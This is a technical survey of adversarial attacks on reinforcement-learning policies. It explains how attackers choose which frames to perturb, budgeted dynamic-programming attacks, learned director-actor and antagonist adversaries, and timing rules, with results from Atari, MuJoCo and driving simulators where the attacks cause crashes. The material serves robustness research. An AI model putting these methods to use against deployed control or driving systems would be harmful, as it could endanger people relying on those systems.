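The attacker has to choose which action to cause as well as when to attack. In a second grid, the attacker can leave each frame alone or apply an untargeted attack, which replaces the victim's preferred move with some other move. If the bad square lies in a direction that neither move leads to, the victim never gets there.

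### Choosing frames of a video

Attackers of video classifiers, which give one label to a whole clip, also choose which frames to change. *TenAd* (2025) describes the same difficulty, that there are "n choose k" ways to select k of n frames. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) ranks the frames by removing the change from one frame at a time. If the classifier still gives the wrong label with high probability, the change to that frame contributes little, and the attack can probably leave the frame unchanged.

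An attack may need to change only a few frames. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021), changing a single frame fooled the video classifier I3D on 99.5% to 100% of clips.

Some of these attackers use reinforcement learning, but their target is a classifier, not a policy. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns to select frames based on their content and the classifier's response to the attack. *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (2021) treats the selection as a Markov decision process whose steps are the attacker's successive choices about a fixed clip.

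In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) train one network to select frames and another to select patches within them. The attack distorts those patches and queries the classifier until the label changes. Against the TSM classifier on HMDB-51, a collection of human action clips, one version succeeded on 90% of clips with an average of 600 queries, compared with 58% and 10,385 queries for the older heuristic attack. The recent AstFocus attack succeeded on every clip with 1,529 queries, but changed the clips more on average.

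Once the label is wrong, Ramesh Babu and colleagues go back and remove unnecessary distortions. They can do so because neither their queries nor the classifier's label changes the clip. An attacker of a live episode gets one attempt at each frame and cannot undo it. Attacks on video classifiers and policies both involve many possible combinations of changes, and in both, two changes that fail separately may work together. Attacking a policy is different because the policy's actions change its later observations.

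### The attacker's own decision process

Zhang and colleagues described this feedback in 2020 with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, rewards R, transition probabilities p and discount factor γ, plus a set B(s) for every state s. The set contains the observations that the attacker may show the victim when the true state is s, for example every screen within 1/255 of the real one. Each step goes as follows:

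1. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses an observation ŝ from B(s).
2. The victim sees only ŝ and draws an action a with probability π(a|ŝ).
3. The environment pays the reward for taking a in the true state s, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a).

The attacker influences the next state only through the victim's action. (The theory assumes that the victim would see the full state if nobody attacked. In Atari games, the stack of four frames stands in for the state.)

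If the victim's policy is fixed, it is simply part of the attacker's surroundings. The attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are the observations it shows. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, state this compactly. Showing ŝ in state s leads to s′ with probability

Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

and earns the attacker the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed:

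−Σ_a π(a|ŝ) R(s, a)

The attacker's problem is therefore the problem that reinforcement learning already solves, and the standard results carry over. Let V*(s) be the lowest expected return the attacker can force from state s. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V*(s′)]

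For a small problem, the attacker can start with any guess for V* and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it to a hundredth of its initial size.

An optimal attack can always be deterministic, with one fixed observation for each state. Choosing at random among several observations gives the average of their results, which cannot be lower than the lowest result.

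Zhang and colleagues use an environment with three states and two actions to show how much damage such an attack can do. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other gives a reward of 1 in the second and third. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a return of 100 from every state. An attacker who can show the victim any of the three states shows it the second state when it is in the first, and the first when it is in the second or third. The victim then always chooses the wrong action, and its return is 0. A policy that picks actions at random has a return of 50 with or without the attack, because its choices don't depend on the observations.

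### Adding a limit on the number of frames

The Bellman equation above lets the attacker act on every frame. To limit an attack to k frames, it is enough to add the remaining budget to the state. Let W(s, k) be the lowest expected return the attacker can force from state s with k attacks left, and V(s) the victim's normal return. With no attacks left, nothing can be done:

W(s, 0) = V(s)

With at least one left, the attacker compares two options. Leaving the frame alone gives

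W_leave = Σ_a π(a|s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) W(s′, k)]

and attacking it gives

W_attack = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) W(s′, k − 1)]

W(s, k) is the smaller of the two. In a game that always ends, the attacker can fill in a table of W backwards from the final states, where the remaining return is zero.

The table avoids listing every possible choice of frames because it merges all histories that lead to the same state with the same number of attacks left. With a budget of ten attacks, it needs only 11 entries per state. The best decision depends on the remaining budget as well as the state, so an attacker with five attacks left may attack a frame that an attacker with one would leave alone. From the next state s′, having one fewer attack left raises the victim's later return by W(s′, k − 1) − W(s′, k). An attack is worth making only if the immediate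 damage, or the harm from leading the victim to a worse state, makes up for that increase.

The recursion above applies to an attacker who changes the finished four-frame stack. If the attacker instead changes individual screens before they enter the stack, the recursion's state must also record which recent screens are altered.

*Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) also uses dynamic programming, which works backwards through a table of values, but its attackers' budgets refill at every step, so they have no reason to save an attack for later. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) shares one budget across a window of several steps, so the attacker must weigh present damage against future damage. However, the attacker alters the victim's actions directly rather than its observations.

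### Where the lost return comes from

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the victim's normal return from the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A wrong move with an advantage of −1 lowers the expected return by 1 if the victim acts normally afterwards. These advantages account for all the return lost in an attack. If the episode starts in s_0, then

return under attack − V(s_0) = E[A(s_0, a_0) + γA(s_1, a_1) + γ²A(s_2, a_2) + …]

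where the average E is over episodes played under the attack. To see why, note that A(s_t, a_t) is on average equal to

r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

If we add these terms with their discounts, each V(s_(t+1)) cancels against the next term, leaving the discounted sum of rewards minus V(s_0).

A frame that the attacker leaves unchanged contributes nothing on average, because V(s) is already the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the victim would choose itself. All the damage therefore comes from attacked frames. But the sum is over the states the victim reaches under attack. An attacker who records a normal episode, computes the worst advantage at every frame and picks the k lowest applies the formula to the wrong states, because after the first attack the episode may no longer pass through the other states picked.

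Measuring how much the victim's behaviour changes is a poor substitute for this sum. Zhang and colleagues proved that the lost return is at most

2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and D is the largest change in the victim's action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state (measured from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this is 19,802 × D. The return in such an environment always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower it by more than 200. The bound therefore has content only if D is about 1% or less. For a DQN policy, D is 1 as soon as the attacker can change a single action anywhere.

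### Two wrong moves in Pong

In a simplified version of Pong, two attacks can together cause a miss when neither would alone. The ball will arrive after two more decisions, and the paddle is already centred on its arrival point. The paddle still hits the ball from one step away, but misses from two. At each decision, the paddle can stay or move one step up or down. The victim keeps the paddle still if it is centred and otherwise moves it back towards that point. An attack can make the victim move the paddle one step away from that point instead. The reward is −1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, without discounting.

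| Decisions attacked | Distance after the first | Distance after the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Hit |
| First only | 1 | 0 | Hit |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | Hit |
| Both | 1 | 2 | Miss |

If only the first decision is attacked, the victim corrects the error. If only the second is attacked, the paddle is off centre but still reaches the ball. In the recursion, W at the starting state is 0 with one attack and −1 with two.

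The advantages of the two wrong moves add up to −1, as they should. The first has an advantage of 0, because the victim would recover if nobody attacked again. The second has an advantage of −1, but only because the paddle is already one step from the centre. At the centre, the same move would have an advantage of 0. An attacker who tests frames one at a time would therefore conclude that neither is worth attacking. The small network that Papernot and colleagues trained on logical AND has the same property, since changing either input alone has no effect. That network combines the two inputs itself, whereas here the paddle's position carries the effect of one attack over to the next.

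If the ball arrives after ten decisions instead of two, the attacker can choose which two to attack in 45 ways. Only attacking the last two makes the victim lose the point, because the victim has time to recover from any earlier wrong move. The recursion finds this pair without trying each one. With two attacks left, it assigns a value of −1 to waiting and 0 to attacking at each of the first eight decisions.

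The action the attacker induces also matters. Suppose the paddle is one step out of position and the victim would normally move it back. An untargeted attack counts as successful if it makes the victim stay still instead, but the paddle still hits the ball. The attacker has then changed both of the victim's actions without winning the point. To win it, the attacker needs a targeted attack that makes the victim move the paddle further away.

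### Learning an attack when there are too many states

No attacker can fill in such a table for a real Atari game, because the input to the policy has 28,224 values, each with up to 256 levels, and the attacker usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. But the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, so the attacker can use the same learning algorithms that trained the victim.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, did this with PPO:

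1. A network receives the true state and outputs a change Δ.
2. The attack adds Δ to the state and clips the result to the permitted set B(s).
3. The victim acts on the result, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state.
4. The network receives −r as its own reward, and PPO updates it after a batch of such steps.

The attacker must run the victim many times in an environment where it can observe the true states and rewards, but it doesn't need the victim's gradients. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the result, because a trained network only approximates the best attack.

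They first applied the theory to a grid world whose victim used no neural network. The attacker could make the victim see a neighbouring square instead of its true one. Without an attack, the victim walked to the target and received a reward of 1. Under the attack, it kept walking into a trap and lost 1 from its reward each time, so its total undiscounted reward fell without limit. Its table gave the correct action for every square, so it failed because it trusted the false observation, and a more accurate network would not have prevented this.

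The main tests used four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots earn reward for moving forward, and their observations are lists of 11 to 111 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Two earlier attacks, MAD and Robust Sarsa, don't plan a sequence of attacks. MAD changes each observation to alter the victim's action as much as possible. Robust Sarsa first learns the victim's Q-values by watching it, then steers it towards actions with low Q-values.

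*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) added a learned attack that splits the work between two parts. The table gives the average reward per episode for PPO victims under each of the four attacks. All four changed every frame, and for any given robot they had the same L-infinity limit.

| Robot | Numbers observed | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned, one network | Learned, two parts |
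|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The earlier attacks made the robots stop or fall, which leaves a small positive reward. The learned attack made HalfCheetah and Ant run backwards, which illustrates planning well because it takes a long series of coordinated wrong actions. The comparison somewhat favours the learned attack and Robust Sarsa, since Zhang and colleagues trained many versions of each and reported the most damaging one.

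A single network that outputs the whole change works poorly when the observation is an image. For an Atari game, it has to choose 28,224 numbers per frame and learn from the score alone which of them mattered. Sun and colleagues use the fact that the attacker affects the game only through the victim's actions, so two altered screens that lead to the same action probabilities have the same effect on everything that follows. The attacker can therefore plan in terms of actions, of which an Atari game has at most 18, and use a gradient method to find the pixel changes.

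They call the planning part the director and the other part the actor. Against a DQN victim, the director looks at the true state and names an action that the victim should take. The actor then searches the permitted screens for the one that most favours this action over its strongest rival:

maximise π(â|ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a|ŝ), with ŝ in B(s)

Here â is the action the director chose, so this is an ordinary targeted attack. The victim then acts, and the director learns from the negative of the victim's reward. Because that reward depends on what the victim actually did, the director also learns which actions the actor often fails to cause in a given state.

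When the victim chooses actions at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the limit allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one optimal attack always lies at the outer edge of what the attacker can reach, so pushing to the limit doesn't rule out an optimal attack. They also proved that an optimal director and an actor that solves its own problem exactly together produce an optimal attack, though in practice both parts are approximate.

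The results for DQN victims show how much the split helps on images. The figures are average scores over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | L-infinity limit | No attack | Discourage the preferred action | Aim for the lowest Q-value | Learned, one network | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
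| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The single network had almost no effect in four of the five games. It trained for the same number of steps as the director, and might have improved with more. Huang and colleagues' attack, which discourages the preferred action, often did fairly well without any planning. A version with a better optimiser reached 2,337 in Seaquest, level with the director and actor. How much planning helps therefore varies a lot from game to game.

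In four of these games, aiming for the action with the lowest Q-value did less damage than only discouraging the best action. This may be partly because a tiny change can often push the victim off its first choice but cannot push it all the way to its last. The advantage identity suggests another reason. A Q-value is the expected return if the victim acts normally from the next frame on, which it doesn't do if the attacker changes every frame.

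A limit of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one step on the 255-step scale, so rounding the screen to 8-bit values would erase the change. The attacker in these tests therefore has to alter the network's input after any conversion from the screen. An attacker who can only alter the picture itself would need a larger limit.

Both learned attacks are optimal in theory, so their results would agree if training had found the optimum. But the single network did clearly better on HalfCheetah, and the director and actor did better on Ant. The return under a learned attack is therefore only an upper bound on the victim's true worst case, just as a published minimum distance for a classifier is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The single network needs only black-box access to the victim, while the actor needs the victim's gradients.

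Qiaoben and colleagues separate planning from changing the pixels in a different way. They first train their own policy, without involving the victim, to earn the lowest possible return in the game. They then change the victim's observations so that its action probabilities come as close as possible to those of this deceptive policy. The first stage is efficient because it is an ordinary training run with the reward reversed. But the deceptive policy is trained as if the attacker could cause any action at any time. With a tight limit on pixel changes, the victim may follow only part of the plan and end up in a harmless state. Sun and colleagues' director instead learns which actions it can cause.

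These adversaries change every frame, and Zhang and colleagues also use theirs to train more robust victims. An attacker that can change only k frames also has to work out when to attack. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists simple timing rules based on the victim's preferences or value estimates, and the antagonist attack, which trains a second policy to find the critical moments.

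## Choosing frames from the policy's own preferences

An attacker who can change only a few frames has to know which ones matter, but a real game is too large to tabulate every consequence. In 2017, Lin and colleagues instead used the victim policy's own output to choose frames. They reasoned that when the policy strongly prefers one action, the alternatives would probably reduce its reward, so this is a good moment to attack.

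### The strategically-timed attack

It is too hard to optimize which frames to attack and how to change them together under a budget, so in their strategically-timed attack, Lin and colleagues first decide when to attack and then how.

The timing depends on a preference score:

c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

The score c(s_t) is the probability of the policy's most preferred action minus that of its least preferred. It is 0 if all actions are equally likely and close to 1 if the policy is almost certain of one action. The attacker sets a threshold β and attacks whenever c(s_t) ≥ β. In one Pong episode, an attack at frame 84, when the ball was about to arrive and c(s_t) was above β, changed an upward move into a downward one, and the victim missed the ball. An attack at frame 25, when the ball was far away and c(s_t) was below β, did the victim no harm.

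Lin and colleagues change the frame using Carlini and Wagner's method as a targeted attack, with the victim's least preferred action as the target. The L-infinity limit is 0.007, a little under two steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

A DQN has no action probabilities, so the attack first converts its Q-values with the softmax function:

p(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

The score is then the largest p minus the smallest. The temperature T controls how strongly differences in Q-value affect the probabilities, and Lin and colleagues set it to 1.

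The threshold β replaces the limit Γ on the number of attacked frames but does not enforce it, since that number depends on how often the score reaches β. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) object in *Less is More* that such rules need manual tuning.

Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C policies on five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They varied β and looked for the lowest attack rate that reduced the return as much as attacking every frame. On average, this rate was 25%.

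So about three quarters of the attacks in a full attack were unnecessary. But the experiment didn't compare this method with attacking randomly chosen frames at the same rate, so it doesn't show that the preference score was a good way to choose. If attacking every frame already pushes the return to its minimum, many other ways of choosing which frames to leave unattacked might keep it there.

### Attacking when the victim expects a reward

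Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used another output of the victim's network, A3C's estimate of the expected return V(s). They attacked when this value was above a threshold, 1.4 in their experiment, reasoning that a high value means the victim is close to earning a reward.

They tested the rule on an A3C policy for Pong, using the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 0.001. The rule altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Altering every tenth frame, regardless of its value, affected about 125 frames per episode and did much less damage.

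This comparison nearly equalises the number of attacks, unlike Lin and colleagues'. But altering every tenth frame is a weak way to choose frames without guidance. In the simplified Pong game, the victim misses only if the attacker attacks both of the last two decisions before the ball arrives. Attacks ten decisions apart can never do that, while random attacks at the same rate would do it for about one ball in 100.

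Value estimates probably change gradually, so frames above the threshold tend to come in runs. Some of the rule's advantage may therefore come from attacking several frames in a row, whatever their value. A better control would attack randomly placed runs of the same length.

A high value also doesn't mean that the next action matters. Once the opponent has missed the ball, V(s) is high, but an attack gains nothing because the victim is about to score whatever it does. Conversely, in a state with a value of 0.5, forcing one particular action may lower the expected return to −0.5, but the threshold of 1.4 would skip this state.

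Very low values are no better as a signal. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) points out that when a collision is imminent, all actions may have similar Q-values because none can prevent it.

### A junction and a straight road

The preference rule has a similar problem. It measures how strongly the policy prefers its chosen action, but the attacker needs to know how much reward a wrong action would lose. Suppose a driving policy passes a junction and a straight stretch of road, and the attacker can alter one frame. In each place there is one correct action and one wrong one, and the policy samples from its action probabilities.

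| | Junction | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct action | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the wrong action | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Preference score | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Cost of an error | 10 | 1 |
| Expected cost without an attack | 4 | 0.01 |
| Cost if the attack forces the error | 10 | 1 |
| Damage added by the attack | 6 | 0.99 |

Under the preference rule, the attacker attacks on the straight and adds a cost of 0.99, when an attack at the junction would have added 6. If the policy always takes its most likely action, an attack adds 1 on the straight and 10 at the junction. No threshold selects the junction alone, because any β low enough to include it also includes the straight.

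The added damage is the probability of the correct action multiplied by the damage an error would cause. Confidence matters because an attack adds no damage when the victim would have made the error anyway. But with two actions, the probability of the preferred one only ranges from 0.5 to 1, while the damage from an error can vary without limit.

The rule may also pick the frame that is harder to attack. The difference between the two actions' scores before the softmax is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 at the junction and ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 on the straight. If the network is equally sensitive to its input in both places, reversing its preference on the straight takes an input change about 11 times as large, which a tight limit on the size of the change may not allow.

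A policy can be uncertain at a dangerous junction because its training included few junctions, or because its observations don't show the cross traffic clearly enough to tell which action is safe. According to *Sharpening the Spear*, the best time to attack a driving policy at an intersection is often during the crossing, when traffic is most unpredictable. One would also expect a policy to be uncertain then.

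The victim's preferences also reflect its own reward, which may differ from the attacker's aim. Fan and colleagues trained driving policies with a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. Such a policy can strongly prefer accelerating even when not accelerating would only make the trip slower. The researchers therefore rewarded their attacker only for collisions.

### When confidence does follow the cost

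The assumption has some theoretical support. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, describe the entropy bonus that actor-critic methods such as A3C add during training. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and the bonus keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. Suppose training finds, separately for each state, the probabilities that maximise

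Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a) + τH(π)

where H is the entropy and τ the weight of the bonus. The solution makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). With two actions whose Q-values differ by Δ, the preference score is

c = tanh(Δ / 2τ)

which rises with Δ. Under these conditions, a higher score does mean a costlier mistake.

But the score levels off quickly. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.1 already gives a score above 0.999, so no practical threshold can separate it from a difference of 1 or 10. The rule can then separate frames where the action matters from frames where it doesn't, but not small mistakes from disastrous ones. This may be good enough in Pong, where every missed ball loses one point, but not in driving, where some mistakes are far worse than others.

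Real policies only partly fit this picture. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) compares the preference score with true criticality, defined as the expected drop in return if the victim takes a given number of random actions in a row. True criticality was measured by replaying the Atari games Pong and Beamrider from chosen moments. The paper then uses the relationship between the two measures to convert each score into a safety margin, the number of random actions the victim can take before its return is likely to fall by more than a set amount.

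For an A3C policy in Beamrider, 47% of the victim's losses fell within the lowest 5% of safety margins. A score unrelated to the stakes would put only about 5% of the losses there, so the preference score carries some information about the stakes, although more than half of the losses happened elsewhere. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses the same definitions, also reports that the relationship between such scores and true criticality is often noisy.

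Grushin and colleagues also point out a weakness in the usual test of these scores, which is to attack the highest-scoring frames. This test exposes high-scoring frames that don't matter but misses critical frames that score low. An experiment like Lin and colleagues' would therefore not reveal a missed junction.

A recent result in *CARL* seems to contradict the assumption. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents built on large language models that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, they sampled alternative actions from the agent's own policy and measured how much the final reward varied. The agents were less certain in the states where the reward varied most. When a high-variation state and a low-variation state are picked at random, the agent is less certain in the high-variation state about 71% of the time, ignoring ties.

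This counts against the preference rule less than it appears to, because a confident agent rarely samples a different action and so shows little variation, however much the choice matters. If a wrong action does equal harm in both cases, action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give about five times the variation of 0.99 and 0.01. An attacker can force the action that the agent would almost never choose, but this measure gives that action very little weight.

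### How temperature distorts the score for DQN

For a DQN victim, the attacker chooses the temperature, and this choice can change which frame ranks higher. Suppose one state has a single good action and five that are worse by 1, while another state has five equally good actions and a sixth that is worse by 2.

| | One good action | One bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
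| Preference score, T = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Preference score, T = 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Preference score, T = 10 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Highest Q-value minus lowest | 1 | 2 |
| Highest Q-value minus average | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The attack targets the least preferred action, so the victim loses 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. At T = 1, the setting Lin and colleagues use, the score ranks the two states in the wrong order. The five good actions in the second state share the probability, so none looks strongly preferred. At T = 10 the order is right, because at high temperatures the score is roughly proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values.

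An attacker who has the Q-values can use that difference directly. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists it and the highest-minus-average version among existing measures of a state's importance. The latter measures how much expected return the victim loses by acting at random, so it suits an attacker who cannot control which wrong action the victim takes.

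Equivalent actions can lower the preference score for A3C too. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects: up, down and stay. If the policy assigns all its probability to moving up but splits it equally between two actions that do so, its score is 0.5 instead of 1.

Training can also keep differences between penalties out of the Q-values themselves. As Behzadan and Munir explain, DQN keeps rewards between −1 and +1 to stabilize training. If it does this by clipping each reward, an immediate penalty of 10 at the junction and one of 1 on the straight both count as −1, and no temperature can recover the difference.

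### Scores for continuous actions

A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so a policy that outputs one has a probability density instead of a probability for each action. If the density is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it peaks at about 0.4/σ and falls toward zero on either side, so the preference score depends only on σ. Measuring the angle in radians instead of degrees multiplies the score by about 57. Many PPO implementations learn a single σ for all states, which makes the score the same in every frame. A bell curve also has no least preferred action to serve as the target. Some policies output only the action itself, with no distribution to score.

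Entropy works for both discrete and continuous actions, and Qu and colleagues' later attack uses it to choose frames. But it also measures the policy's confidence, not how much reward a wrong action would lose, and training can distort it. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) found Q-values more reliable than entropy for policies whose training rewards high entropy. Entropy can also be misleading if the environment treats every command beyond full braking as full braking. A policy can then have high entropy because it spreads its probability over many such commands, even though it always brakes fully.

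*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) instead identifies critical states by how much the Q-value varies between actions. For continuous actions, an attacker could estimate this variation by sampling some of them. For robots that follow instructions, *ANNIE* (2025) trains a model to predict how much the attack must change the action, and attacks more often when that change is large.

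Fan and colleagues drop the score and train an attacker to decide both when to attack and which acceleration to cause. Against a PPO policy making a left turn across traffic, the attacker caused collisions in 96% of episodes with an average of 2.5 attacks. A version that attacked at every step caused collisions in 98% with an average of 17.4 attacks.

### Tests against random and periodic timing

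Direct comparisons of the preference rule with random timing at the same attack rate are hard to find, even in recent work. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for continuous control, runs its sparse attacks at fixed intervals, and the closest recent experiments test learned timing.

In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) attack driving policies in the CARLA simulator by replacing current sensor data with data from ten steps earlier. The policy receives a camera image and a list of numbers, such as its speed, and the attacker can make up to 30 replacements in an episode of at most 50 steps. A PPO policy crashed in 6.8% of episodes without an attack. Attacks at random times raised the crash rate to 12.0% when they delayed both inputs, but the rate was only 4.0% when they delayed one input picked at random. An attacker that learned when to attack and which input to delay caused crashes in 35.6% of episodes,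 with about 24 attacks in each.

Timing probably explains some of this gap, but the choice of input may also contribute. Delaying one input means the image and the numbers no longer match, while delaying both gives the policy a consistent but outdated view. A cleaner test would have the random attacker delay the same input as the learned attacker. Because about half of the steps were attacked, the experiment also can't show how much timing matters when the attacker can attack only a few steps.

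*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares several timing rules for an attacker who blocks control signals instead of altering observations. While the attacker blocks the signal, the machine keeps applying the last command it received. Periodic blocking failed to crash a simulated pendulum in 97% of episodes. A greedy rule, which blocks the signal whenever that would push the system further from balance at the next step, failed to crash a simulated quadrotor in 42% of episodes. A learned attacker crashed every system in every episode.

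Against the standard pendulum controller, the learned attacker blocked the signal in one unbroken run from the first step, which again suggests that evenly spaced attacks are a weak baseline. The greedy rule has a different weakness. It never blocks the signal near the balance point, where a block may do no immediate harm but still be needed to start the system drifting.

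## Choosing frames by their predicted consequences

The preference score shows how strongly the victim favours one action, and it can be high where a mistake costs little. An attacker who can predict what happens next can estimate the cost itself, by comparing the future after a forced mistake with the future without one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two attacks based on this idea. The critical point attack makes the comparison with a learned model of the environment, while the antagonist attack trains a second policy to find the costly mistakes by trial and error. (The Sun, Zheng and colleagues who built the director and actor are a different group.)

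### Comparing two futures

The critical point attack repeats these steps at every frame:

1. Predict the state M steps ahead if nobody interferes. The model predicts each next state from the current state and action, and the victim's policy supplies the actions.
2. For every possible sequence of N actions, predict the state M steps ahead if the attacker forces those N actions and the victim then acts normally. M is at least N.
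3. Score the predicted states with a function T, which measures danger, and compute the damage measure D = |T(state with the attack) − T(state without it)|.
4. If D exceeds a threshold Δ for some sequence, force that sequence over the next N frames. Otherwise, leave the frame alone and start again at the next one.

To force an action, the attacker alters the frame with Carlini and Wagner's method, using that action as the target.

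In the driving simulator TORCS, T is the car's distance from the middle of the road. The attacker forces one action and looks three steps ahead, because a steering error takes a few steps to have an effect. The victim, trained with DDPG, a method for continuous actions, outputs a steering angle, and the attacker compares 200 possible angles. In one example, no angle caused enough predicted damage at step 36, so the attacker waited. At step 64, the attacker predicted that one angle would put the car in danger by step 67, so it attacked.

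In Pong and Breakout, T is the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the victim's edge of the screen. Sun and colleagues found that it took two wrong actions to make the paddle miss, as in the simplified Pong game. The critical point attack finds such pairs because it tests whole sequences of actions.

Testing every action sequence soon takes a lot of computation. Pong's six actions give 36 sequences of length two and 7,776 of length five, and 200 steering angles give 40,000 sequences of length two.

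Because step 3 takes an absolute value, the rule can trigger an attack that helps the car. Suppose the car is about to drift 0.9 units from the middle of the road, and a forced action would bring it back to the middle. D is then 0.9, so an attacker with a threshold below 0.9 would force that action. The rule also doesn't account for a budget. It attacks at the first opportunity that meets the threshold, while the budgeted recursion would save an attack if a better opportunity lay ahead.

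### Training a second policy to attack

The antagonist attack doesn't need T, which someone has to write for each task. At each frame, a network receives the state and outputs a number p and an action a′. If p is above 0.5 and the attacker has made fewer than N attacks in the episode, the attacker alters the frame to make the victim take a′. The network's reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Sun and colleagues trained the network with PPO for the Atari games and used 8 million frames for each simulated robot.

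This resembles a learned version of the budgeted recursion, except that the network doesn't receive the number of attacks left, so it cannot be more selective with its last attack than with its first. This makes no difference with a budget of one attack, but with a budget of five the network may waste attacks on moderately good frames early in the episode.

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) describes an attacker who receives a penalty of 1 for each altered frame instead of having a fixed limit on the number of frames. If the attacker adds this penalty to the victim's return and minimises the total, it can decide whether to attack from the state alone, because earlier attacks don't reduce the number it can still make. However, the attacker no longer directly sets the number of attacked frames.

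### What the frame counts compare

Sun and colleagues reported the smallest number of altered frames that was enough to greatly reduce the victim's return:

| Task | Preference timing | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |
| Inverted pendulum | not applicable | not reported | 2 |
| Hopper | not applicable | not reported | 1 |
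| HalfCheetah | not applicable | not reported | 5 |
| Walker | not applicable | not reported | 3 |

The last four tasks are MuJoCo simulations with continuous actions, which the preference score cannot handle. In the usual versions of three of them, the episode ends when the robot or pendulum falls, so one mistake can lose all later reward. HalfCheetah has no such rule, and the attack needed the most frames there.

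The Atari counts cover much less than a full episode. Sun and colleagues give the antagonist's count for "one life cycle", and the figures for preference timing also suggest a short stretch. Six altered frames at the reported attack rate of 9.0% imply about 67 frames in total for Pong, and five at 4.5% imply about 111 for Breakout. A game of Pong lasts until one side has 21 points, so at two altered frames per point, making the victim lose all 21 would take about 42. In TORCS, a crash ends the episode, so altering one frame can be enough for the whole episode.

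In the Atari games, the critical point attack's advantage over preference timing is also smaller than the introduction to Sun and colleagues' paper suggests. The introduction compares the new attacks with the 25% attack rate that Lin and colleagues reported as an average over five games, but preference timing needed a much lower rate in Sun and colleagues' own tests. Compared with preference timing in those tests, the critical point attack reduced the number of attacked frames by a factor of 3 in Pong and 2.5 in Breakout. Its damage measure and the preference score also selected similar moments in both games.

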